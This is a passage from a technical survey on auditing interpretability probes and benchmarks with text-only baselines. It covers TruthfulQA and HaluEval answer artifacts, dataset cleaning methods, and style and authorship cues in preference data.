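Garg also computed text-only floors for four influential studies of what language models represent, including one on truth. Some of the claims held up, while the text largely explained others.

### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself from almost any representation that identifies the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and a probe learns to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can only memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

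| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation, because the network does nearly as well on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself, so the representation may have made the random labels easy to learn.

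Selectivity doesn't detect artifacts. A linear probe that relies on answer length can fail to memorise random labels, so it will look selective. But researchers can design the random labels around a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a cue. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the labels' link to position and removed their other links to the states. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they used more than position.

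In a harmfulness dataset, an auditor could shuffle labels within each source dataset. If a source contains only malicious or only benign prompts, shuffling leaves its labels unchanged, and no test on those prompts can distinguish the effect of harmfulness from the effect of the source.

### A ladder of text baselines

Since the text classifier's limits determine what the comparison means, it helps to run several classifiers with different limits.

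| Text baseline | What it can use | What it means if the probe does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Length and punctuation | The form of the text | The score is no evidence that the probe responds to meaning |
| Word counts or short character sequences | Vocabulary and spelling, but little word order | Vocabulary is enough for this dataset, whether or not the words are relevant to the label |
| Sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model) | Topic and general meaning | A general-purpose summary of the text is enough, and nothing specific to the probed model is needed |
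| Fine-tuned text model | Word order, context and any cue in the training data | The text supports the same predictions, so the probe's advantage may only be its low cost |
| Language-model judge with instructions but no training | Whatever it can infer from reading | A good reader can recognise the property, so the probe has not revealed anything hidden |

When a word-count baseline matches a probe, the result counts against the probe more for some labels than for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word and word-pair counts reached an AUROC of 0.904 for toxicity, which often depends on particular words. For sentiment they reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method using activations, because phrases such as "not bad" must be read as a whole. Harmful prompts seem closer to toxicity, since Wang and colleagues found that naive Bayes, a simple word-count method, came close to probes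 on them. Results can also differ between labels in one dataset. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes for types of reasoning step beat word counts overall, but not for the step of breaking a problem into parts, where models tend to use stock phrases.

No one type of text classifier is always the strongest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests classifiers based on single words, word pairs, character sequences and length against a probe that detects unsafe prompts, and uses the best one, based on character sequences, as the baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds another baseline, a classifier that uses the average of the vectors the model looks up for each token before any processing. If a probe on later layers can't beat this classifier, the network's computation has added nothing that the probe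 can use.

The probe and the text classifier also need the same text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cuts the baseline's input at the character where it takes the activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a classifier trained on the prompt and finds that the probes have a small advantage before the model reasons and a large one afterwards. But by then the activations also depend on the written reasoning, which the prompt-only classifier doesn't receive, so some of the advantage may come from that extra text.

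A language-model judge can do worse than simpler text baselines because, without training examples, it can't learn a dataset's artifacts and may misunderstand what the label means. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a judge had an AUROC of 0.480, slightly below chance, while word counts had about 0.65, so beating the judge showed little. In other settings judges are hard to beat, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o the transcripts that their deception probe was monitoring. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text-reading monitors as mixed.

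### Items on which the classifiers disagree

In the worked example above, a probe that copied the word-count classifier's predictions and a probe whose mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's had the same score, but the second disagreed with the classifier on 320 of 1,000 items. An auditor can start by counting such disagreements. Some are expected, since two word-count classifiers trained on different samples also disagree sometimes. If the probe and the classifier disagree much more often than that, they are probably using different information, and reading the items they disagree on may show what that information is.

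A text classifier and a probe can agree on every example and still use different features. On Geirhos and colleagues' original pictures of stars and moons, a classifier based on shape and one based on position would have agreed every time. They would have given different answers only if the shapes were moved.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such items for text. They trained probes on four language models to predict three labels for what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing an external system. On ordinary test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5–94.8% of the time, and classifiers based on words or sentence embeddings did so 83.3–86.0% of the time. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests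 a live inventory search, but the answer is in the request.

On these requests, the text classifiers fell to 36–39% and the probes to 58–62%. The wider gap shows that the probes used something the text classifiers missed. But the probes lost 30 to 34 points, so they too may depend partly on misleading wording. The requests could also be harder for other reasons, because language models wrote and screened them to be deceptive.

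### Removing the probe's direction

Another way to investigate a probe is to intervene on the language model. The researcher deletes the probe's direction from the activations as the model runs,

h′ = h − (h·w)w, with w scaled to length 1,

and measures how much worse the model gets at a task. Researchers commonly take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

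*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why neither conclusion follows. Suppose the activations store a label twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the label is still present. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it may rely heavily on the label.

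Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on formal tasks. On a task about nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, while a newly fitted probe was still 100% accurate. On two other tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and composing permutations, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe, deleted its direction and fitted another, until probes fell to chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The models lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%, so the models had relied on the information the probes found.

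This procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and a model may store the same information nonlinearly. The removal was also often incomplete, and in larger pretrained models probes fell to chance in only four of 16 cases. Even a clean result would show only what the language model needs for its task. A probe could still be reading an artifact, since a model may well need to know a text's length or format.

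### Labels that depend on the model

Some labels depend on the model as well as the text. Whether a prompt is a request for a weapon has the same answer for every model, but one model may be able to name the capital of Peru when another can't, so the same question can need different labels. A text classifier can learn that a model tends to fail on obscure topics, but it has no direct access to what that model has memorised. It may therefore do badly even if the dataset is free of artifacts, and a probe may beat it because the model's activations carry information that the text lacks.

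*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares two such labels on 784 factual questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the activations just before the answer was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text baseline at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The advantage in predicting whether the answer would be correct was about three points or less, which was within the noise. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode that decision, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

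A model may still represent a property when a text classifier matches the probe. On questions from another dataset, PopQA, the probe's advantage over the text classifier in predicting correctness was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. For refusals on the original questions, the advantage for Llama was only 2.2 points, perhaps because it refused 97.5% of the questions it failed about events after its training cutoff. Most of those questions mention a year, so the refusal can be predicted from the text. The result for Qwen was clearer, but its refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction mostly corresponds to the word "as". The probe seems to have detected the next word rather than a general awareness of ignorance.

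A stricter baseline for these labels uses the activations of a different model reading the same question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, and they did about as well as probes on the model itself. But the models' results matched, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so one model's success was a good predictor of another's. On questions where the results differed, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for maths.

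The size of that factual advantage is hard to interpret. On these questions, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed is misleading about the first model, so the baseline does worse than it would on ordinary questions. Still, if both probes had detected only the general difficulty of the question, selecting the disagreements should not have consistently favoured one of them.

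The same reasoning applies to a safety classifier's mistakes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that a probe on a safety classifier caught 29–81% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed. A text baseline using word and character counts caught 7–56% and trailed the probe by at least 21.6 points in every comparison. The baseline's untuned default setting may account for part of the gap, but wording alone also predicts a particular classifier's failures poorly.

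For model-dependent labels, the model's uncertainty about its own output can serve as another baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a classifier based on the entropy of the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.760 for the probe. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe also led word counts by 0.11, which would have looked much more impressive without the entropy baseline.

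## Truthfulness benchmarks solvable without the question

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Researchers use it to test whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and to train and test truth probes on its answers. The default task is to answer in free text, but this is hard to grade, so many researchers use a multiple-choice version with one true answer and several false ones. The obvious partial-input test for this version is to hide the question.

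### Picking the odd one out

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that he and Mark Kurzeja could find most of the true answers with the question hidden, using two simple rules. One rule eliminates any option that implies another. If the options include "Jesus turned water into wine" and "water can be turned into wine", the first can't be the only correct answer, because it would make the second correct too.

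The other rule picks the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. In most of the options you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself, but in the true one nothing happens. The rule works because TruthfulQA includes several versions of many falsehoods, to help graders recognise them in free-text answers. As multiple-choice options, these versions resemble each other, so the true answer stands out.

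Turner went through 256 questions by hand. Random guessing would get 22.4% right, and always picking the odd one out would get 73%. A small decision tree that tries two rules and guesses from whichever set of remaining options is smaller would get 79.6% if someone applied the rules perfectly. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied them, also without the questions, it got 66.6%.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a binary version that has one true and one false answer per question, so there is no odd one out. Nearly all the models they tested on both versions scored higher on the binary one, which they took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% on the binary version and only about 22% on the old one.

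The odd-one-out rule matters less for probes than for models taking the test, because a probe usually scores one answer at a time and so can't compare the options. It can use only cues within a single answer, and the binary version has those too.

### A model that sees only the answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the true answer from the two options alone. They trained it on a random half of the questions, and it was right on 83% of the other half. DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters, did about as well.

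Chandak and colleagues point out that such a score is only a lower bound on how separable the answers are. If the true answer is equally likely to come first or second, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two orderings. It is 0 if nothing distinguishes them and 1 if a classifier could always tell them apart. An accuracy of 83% implies a TV of at least 0.66, and a better classifier could only raise that figure. The score doesn't reveal what the model used, however. It might have picked up on style, or it might simply have known that watermelons don't grow in stomachs.

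### Six surface features

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for cues unrelated to knowledge using a *surface baseline*, a classifier given only shallow features of the text. They computed six features for each of the 1,580 answers to the 790 questions in the binary version, then trained a logistic regression to label each answer true or false. Both answers to a question stayed on the same side of the training and test split. The classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715.

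They then dropped one feature at a time:

| Feature dropped | AUROC without it |
|---|---|
| Number of negation words | 0.641 |
| Average word length | 0.690 |
| Rate of hedging words, such as "probably" | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 0.709 |
| Whether the answer opens with a negation | 0.714 |
| Number of different words divided by total words | 0.718 |

Negation matters most. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Dropping the opening-negation feature alone makes almost no difference, because the count of negation words still includes the opening word. Dropping both negation features lowers the AUROC to 0.592. Three words account for nearly all of the negation effect. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and none.

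### The same features on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same classifier on 13 other datasets. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Text the classifier sees | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Answer | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Answer | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (binary) | Answer | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypothesis | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 55.8% | 0.591 |
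| OpenBookQA | Answer option | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Answer option | 50.2% | 0.509 |

AUROC is the better measure here, since the 75.0% on OpenBookQA is just the majority rate: three of its four options are wrong.

HaluEval is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, meaning fluent but unfounded statements by a language model. Each item in its question-answering part has a passage, a question, a correct answer and a hallucinated answer. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones. The classifier's AUROC falls from 0.973 to 0.544 without the length features and the two related measures of word length and variety. Turner and Kurzeja had already found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is 93.3% accurate.

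Wrong answers tend to be longer even when nobody wrote them for a benchmark. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had two language models answer questions from three ordinary datasets. The length of a single answer predicted whether it was wrong with an average AUROC of 0.671 for one model and 0.693 for the other. Models may write more when they don't know something, so a detector could legitimately make some use of length. But length is a much stronger predictor in HaluEval, where the difference in length comes from how the right and wrong answers were produced.

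Dataset artifacts can reverse the signal a detector relies on. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a test of low-compute hallucination detectors, reports that in HaluEval's questions and dialogues, hallucinated answers share more words with the source passage than faithful ones do. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and the paper therefore treats high overlap as a sign of hallucination. A detector set up this way could flag answers for sticking closely to their source.

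MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical paper with a false answer written by a language model. Length explains less of its leak, since word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features. The language model's writing habits may explain the rest.

Flaws like these spread when researchers reuse data. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, copies 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval, and the six features score 0.971 on those items. On a published selection of about 100 TruthfulQA questions, meant to give the same results as the full set, the score is 0.702.

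A dataset can score low on the six features and still have artifacts. The features reach only 0.591 on SNLI because they miss the individual words that make hypothesis-only classifiers so accurate there. Namjoo and colleagues designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind, so PIQA's 0.509 shows that its answers are balanced in length, negation and hedging, but they may differ in other ways.

The leak in TruthfulQA is probably also larger than the features show. Chandak and colleagues' model picked the true answer from a pair 83% of the time, while the features did so for 71.5% of random pairs.

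### Removing the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a way to clean such datasets, which they call Audit-Prune. It deletes whole pairs, each made up of the true and the false answer to one question, until the six features can barely tell the two kinds of answer apart. To choose what to delete, it gives each pair i a score:

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |d_if| · 1[d_if · D_f > 0].

The sum runs over features f. β_f is the weight of feature f in the logistic regression, and d_if is how far the true answer in pair i exceeds the false one on that feature, in standard deviations. D_f is the average of d_if over all remaining pairs. The last factor is 1 if d_if and D_f have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs, so only the features where the pair adds to the dataset's imbalance count toward its score.

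For example, suppose that true answers have more negations and more words on average, and that the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. In one pair, the true answer is 1 standard deviation higher on negations and 0.5 lower on words, so the pair's score is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In a second pair, the true answer is 0.5 lower on negations and 2 higher on words, so the score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The first pair therefore goes before the second.

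The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the logistic regression to the remaining pairs and compute its cross-validated AUROC.
2. If the AUROC is above a chosen threshold, score every pair and delete the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the AUROC is at or below the threshold.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC over the threshold. Repeat until no more can return.

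With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune deleted 403 of the 790 pairs and then restored 89, which left 476. Refitting after each deletion was essential. When Namjoo and colleagues instead scored the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

On the remaining 476 pairs, the six features have an AUROC of 0.528, with a 95% interval from 0.503 to 0.557. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the procedure selected the pairs to make it low.

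Cleaning also changed what the benchmark covers. Namjoo and colleagues describe the deletions as broad, and all 37 categories keep at least one pair. But only 6 of 22 superstition questions and 1 of 10 politics questions remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general misconceptions category. The superstition category probably lost so many questions because the true answer is so often that nothing happens.

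The ranking of 14 open models changed little between the full set and the 476 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. The cleaned set can therefore still be used to compare models by accuracy. The stable ranking doesn't show whether the models had been using the cues, because their order would also stay the same if they all benefited about equally.

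### Reversing the cues

A more direct test for probes is to train them on TruthfulQA and then test them on questions with the cues reversed. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new questions about misconceptions in which the false answer looks like a typical true one. The false answer opens with a negation, contains a hedge and runs to 13–18 words, while the true answer is a plain statement of 7–10 words. For example, when the question is whether juice cleanses detox the body, the true answer is that healthy organs eliminate toxins by themselves. The false answer, which begins with "Nothing", is that nothing cleanses toxins as well as fresh juice. A second set contains ordinary factual questions with answers written without regard to style. Each set has 131 questions, and the researchers checked every answer against sources.

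They trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, six of which are generative language models. The classifiers for those six are activation probes in the usual sense, except that they average over all the tokens. The table shows how often each probe scored the true answer above the false one, where chance is 50%.

| Classifier | Reversed cues, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed cues, trained on the 476 | Ordinary questions, trained on all 790 | Ordinary questions, trained on the 476 |
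|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Six surface features | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

Trained on the full dataset, the Llama probe scored the false answer higher than the true one almost three times out of four. The algebra for a reversed cue predicts this when the activations encode the cue more strongly than the truth. Training on the cleaned pairs raised the probe's accuracy by 18 points, but training on random subsets of the same size did not help. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models, including the first three in the table.

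The reversed answers are rather contrived, which may account for some of the errors. An automatic check flagged 40 of 111 pairs because the rewritten false answer might no longer make the same claim as the original. But neither problem can explain the gain from cleaning, since both versions of each probe were tested on the same questions.

The zeros in the last row show that cleaning didn't remove the cues completely. Scaling down all the weights of a logistic regression doesn't change how it ranks two answers. The 476 pairs still lean very slightly in the old direction, and every reversed pair leans strongly in the opposite direction, so the six-feature classifier gets every reversed pair wrong. A probe also has other information, which can outweigh a weak cue.

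Cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine models on the ordinary questions, and none exceeded 68%. The cleaned data made some probes harder to mislead but did not make them good at recognising true statements.

### Filtering without a list of cues

Audit-Prune can only remove cues that someone has thought of. An older method called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs no such list. Researchers introduced it with *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, developed it further. It converts every example into a vector using a pretrained model, then trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data. Each example gets a predictability score:

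share of correct predictions = correct predictions / all predictions made while the example was held out.

AFLite deletes the highest-scoring examples and repeats the process on the rest until too few examples exceed a threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

AFLite reduced the SNLI training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. The accuracy of a hypothesis-only model fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, that of a model given both sentences fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. People don't depend on hypothesis-only cues, so the drop in human accuracy suggests that AFLite also deleted items that were easy for good reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. An example may be predictable to a linear classifier because of an artifact or because the answer is clear, and AFLite doesn't distinguish between the two.

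Namjoo and colleagues applied AFLite to TruthfulQA and stopped at the same size, 476 pairs. The six features still had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it works by minimising that score. Training a model like Chandak and colleagues' on the answers in each cleaned set would be more informative, since it could find cues that neither method targeted.

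GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing descriptions of events. Language models given only the answer options, without training on them, do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### When "no" is the right answer

One objection to the audit is that negation belongs in these answers. Namjoo and colleagues accept that it is often appropriate, because a question about a misconception often assumes something false that the correct answer should deny. According to the objection, a classifier that associates negation with correct answers has learned something real about misconceptions, and deleting the pairs with this pattern makes the benchmark less representative.

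That is a fair point about the benchmark as a sample of misconceptions, but the link between negation and truth comes from the choice of questions. In a collection of surprising facts that people wrongly deny, the true answers would tend to begin with "yes". A truth probe has to work on both collections, so for a probe the cue is an artifact even though every "no" in TruthfulQA is correct. The reversed questions show that this is a practical risk.

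Adding questions whose true answers are affirmative would preserve more of the benchmark than deleting the ones answered "no", but it would take more work because every new answer needs checking.

### Style or world knowledge

The other objection is that the model that scored 83% may have recognised false statements from world knowledge, in which case its score is weak evidence about style.

The six features help separate the two explanations because a classifier that counts words and negations has no knowledge of the world. Its AUROC of 0.715 corresponds to about 22 points above chance when choosing between two random answers, while the fine-tuned model is 33 points above chance on real pairs. Style could therefore account for about two thirds of the model's margin above chance. The rest could come from knowledge, subtler features of style, or both. The model may not have used all the available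 style cues, since knowledge and style often favor the same answer.

As a test of question answering, TruthfulQA has a problem in either case, because a model can pass much of it without the question. But a truth probe is supposed to recognise false statements, so a classifier that does this from knowledge doesn't reveal a flaw in the data. The six-feature score is therefore more damaging for probe research than the other score, even though it is lower.

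### What this means for honesty probes

The surface score is a better baseline than chance for judging a probe on these datasets. By Garg's formula, with 0.715 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on binary TruthfulQA has recovered (0.90 − 0.715) / (1 − 0.715), or 65%, of the available range. On HaluEval QA, a probe with the same AUROC would do worse than the six features. Published probe scores on TruthfulQA can look impressive without this baseline. For instance, *DePass* (2025) reports accuracies often above 90% for linear probes on TruthfulQA and CounterFact.

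Surface cues also complicate research on what models represent. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, translated them or changed their word order, and trained new probes on the altered text. On TruthfulQA and three other datasets, the probes got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. But an answer that opens with "no" in English will usually open with "non" in French, so a probe trained on the translation can still use negation as a cue. Some of the remaining performance on TruthfulQA may have come from such cues, in which case the representation of truth is even more fragile than it appears from the scores.

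Training on these datasets is riskier than testing on them. A probe trained on TruthfulQA can learn to treat negation as a sign of truth and apply that rule to other data. A probe trained on other data benefits from TruthfulQA's cues only if it has learned to favour negation or something correlated with it. In either case, researchers can check for this by splitting the test pairs into three groups: those where the true answer has more negations than the false one, fewer, or the same number. If the probe does well only on the first group, it is probably relying on negation.

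Another option is to keep the questions and discard the prewritten answers. *CHORD* (2026), a hallucination detector, uses HaluEval this way. The language model answers from the passage without seeing the hallucinated answer, which is used only to help grade the model's answer. This removes the contrast between two-word and eleven-word answers. Length can still predict errors, as it did for the models in *The Illusion of Progress*, so the new answers need a surface baseline too.

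## Preference data in which style or authorship reveals the chosen response

Developers often use preference pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses and so guides the training of a language model. It gives a response y to a prompt x the score r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response y1 to response y2 is

P(y1 over y2 | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

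Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, but it doesn't force r to depend on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the gap between the two scores can grow merely because the model gets better at telling the responses apart.

A *response-only audit* is the partial-input baseline for preference data. It scores each response with a function r(y) that never receives the prompt. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%. A *style-only audit* is a surface baseline that uses only the differences between the two responses in features such as length, list formatting, flattery and refusal phrases.

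*Author-model classification* checks whether a classifier can identify which model wrote each response, and whether the author predicts the label. Authorship is a useful cue only if both are true.

A response-only scorer should be compared with a reward model that also sees the prompt, which often scores well below 100% because preference labels are noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model on five open datasets, and in four of them it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. Suppose a reward model with the prompt reaches 75% on a dataset and a response-only scorer reaches 65%. The response-only scorer then achieves 60% of the reward model's gain over chance (15 of 25 points), which is more worrying than its 65% accuracy suggests.

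### Responses that are worse whatever the prompt

A high response-only score is harder to interpret here than in NLI. An NLI hypothesis about a photo can't be judged true or false without the caption, but an insult or a string of random symbols is a bad response to almost any prompt. A scorer can correctly reject such responses without seeing the prompt.

Responses also reveal their prompts. Someone who reads only the two responses to the red-wine question, one about treating the stain and one about buying a new shirt, can guess the question and pick the better answer. A response-only scorer built on a large language model can do the same, so its score reflects general quality and the inferred prompt as well as artifacts. A style-only score is less affected, because a count of list items gives little information about the topic.

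Refusals are an intermediate case. A refusal is a good response to the request for illegal firearms but a bad one to the question about the shirt. A scorer that always rewards or always punishes refusals has therefore learned something about the mix of prompts. Both the mix of prompts and the voters differ between datasets. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot responses, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

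*What's In My Human Feedback?* looks for patterns that reveal the chosen response by converting responses into numerical vectors and breaking these down into features that people can read. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the predictive signal that black-box models achieved, so an auditor has a short list to read. An early version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten concepts, such as using several paragraphs with headers.

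### What separates chosen from rejected in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is the dataset of helpful and harmless responses that Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. *SEAL* (2024) gives the rates of various features among its 160,800 chosen and 160,800 rejected responses. From such rates, an auditor can work out how well a single yes-or-no feature predicts the choice. Take the rule that picks the response with the feature and guesses if both or neither have it. If a share a of chosen responses and a share b of rejected ones have the feature, the rule's accuracy is

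0.5 + (a − b)/2.

For a bad feature, the rule picks the response without it, and a and b change places.

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insult | 0.4% | 1.1% | 50.4% |
| Discriminatory | 1.3% | 2.4% | 50.6% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | 52.4% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | 53.8% |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | 54.0% |

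No single feature predicts the chosen response well, and the most predictive ones are qualities the label should measure anyway. Length is also a weak cue. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report that chosen responses are longer by an average of 16 characters, or 2.87 words, and that the difference is close to zero in most pairs. When they ran a toxicity detector on a sample, nearly all responses scored close to zero, but the rejected ones included more extreme outliers.

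Both audits found refusals equally common among chosen and rejected responses, but Oprea and Bâra put the rate at 72–73% and *SEAL* puts it at 4.8%. At least one of the detectors must count something other than refusals, so an auditor should read some flagged responses before trusting a feature.

A cue can also be hidden when it appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses across the whole dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) explains that HH-RLHF combines two collections made under different instructions. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one. Refusals could easily be rejected more often in the helpful part and chosen more often in the harmless part, and the two effects would cancel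 out in the total.

Such an interaction might explain why adding a refusal flag to the input of Oprea and Bâra's text-based reward model raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.76, although the flag was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Adding length, toxicity and prompt similarity as well raised it to 0.84. A style-only audit should therefore include interactions between features and be run separately on each part of a merged dataset.

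Preference labels can be bad even when style cues are weak. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had chosen as more harmless. They found 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. A scorer trained on these pairs could learn that failing to answer is safe, and no length check would reveal this response-only cue.

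Some defects are simpler. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF. The pairs removed from its training set included 54 with an empty response and 548 with two identical responses.

### When authorship gives the label away

Authorship can be a far stronger cue than any of these features. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested how a model's safety changes when it trains on preference pairs in which authorship reveals the chosen response. They used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model first on 100,000 ordinary examples, half of them about safety, and then on preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

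For this second stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but takes as the reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model being trained gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability it gave before DPO, and β is a constant. Training therefore makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

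The researchers used the same prompts to build the pairs in seven ways. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and the *attack success rate* is the share of replies rated 5. In the table, "best" and "worst" are a reward model's choices.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
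| Chosen by people in the original dataset | The model's own | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the six | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the eleven | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | Rejected by people in the original dataset | 0.27 | 0.26 |
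| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 0.16 | 0.14 |

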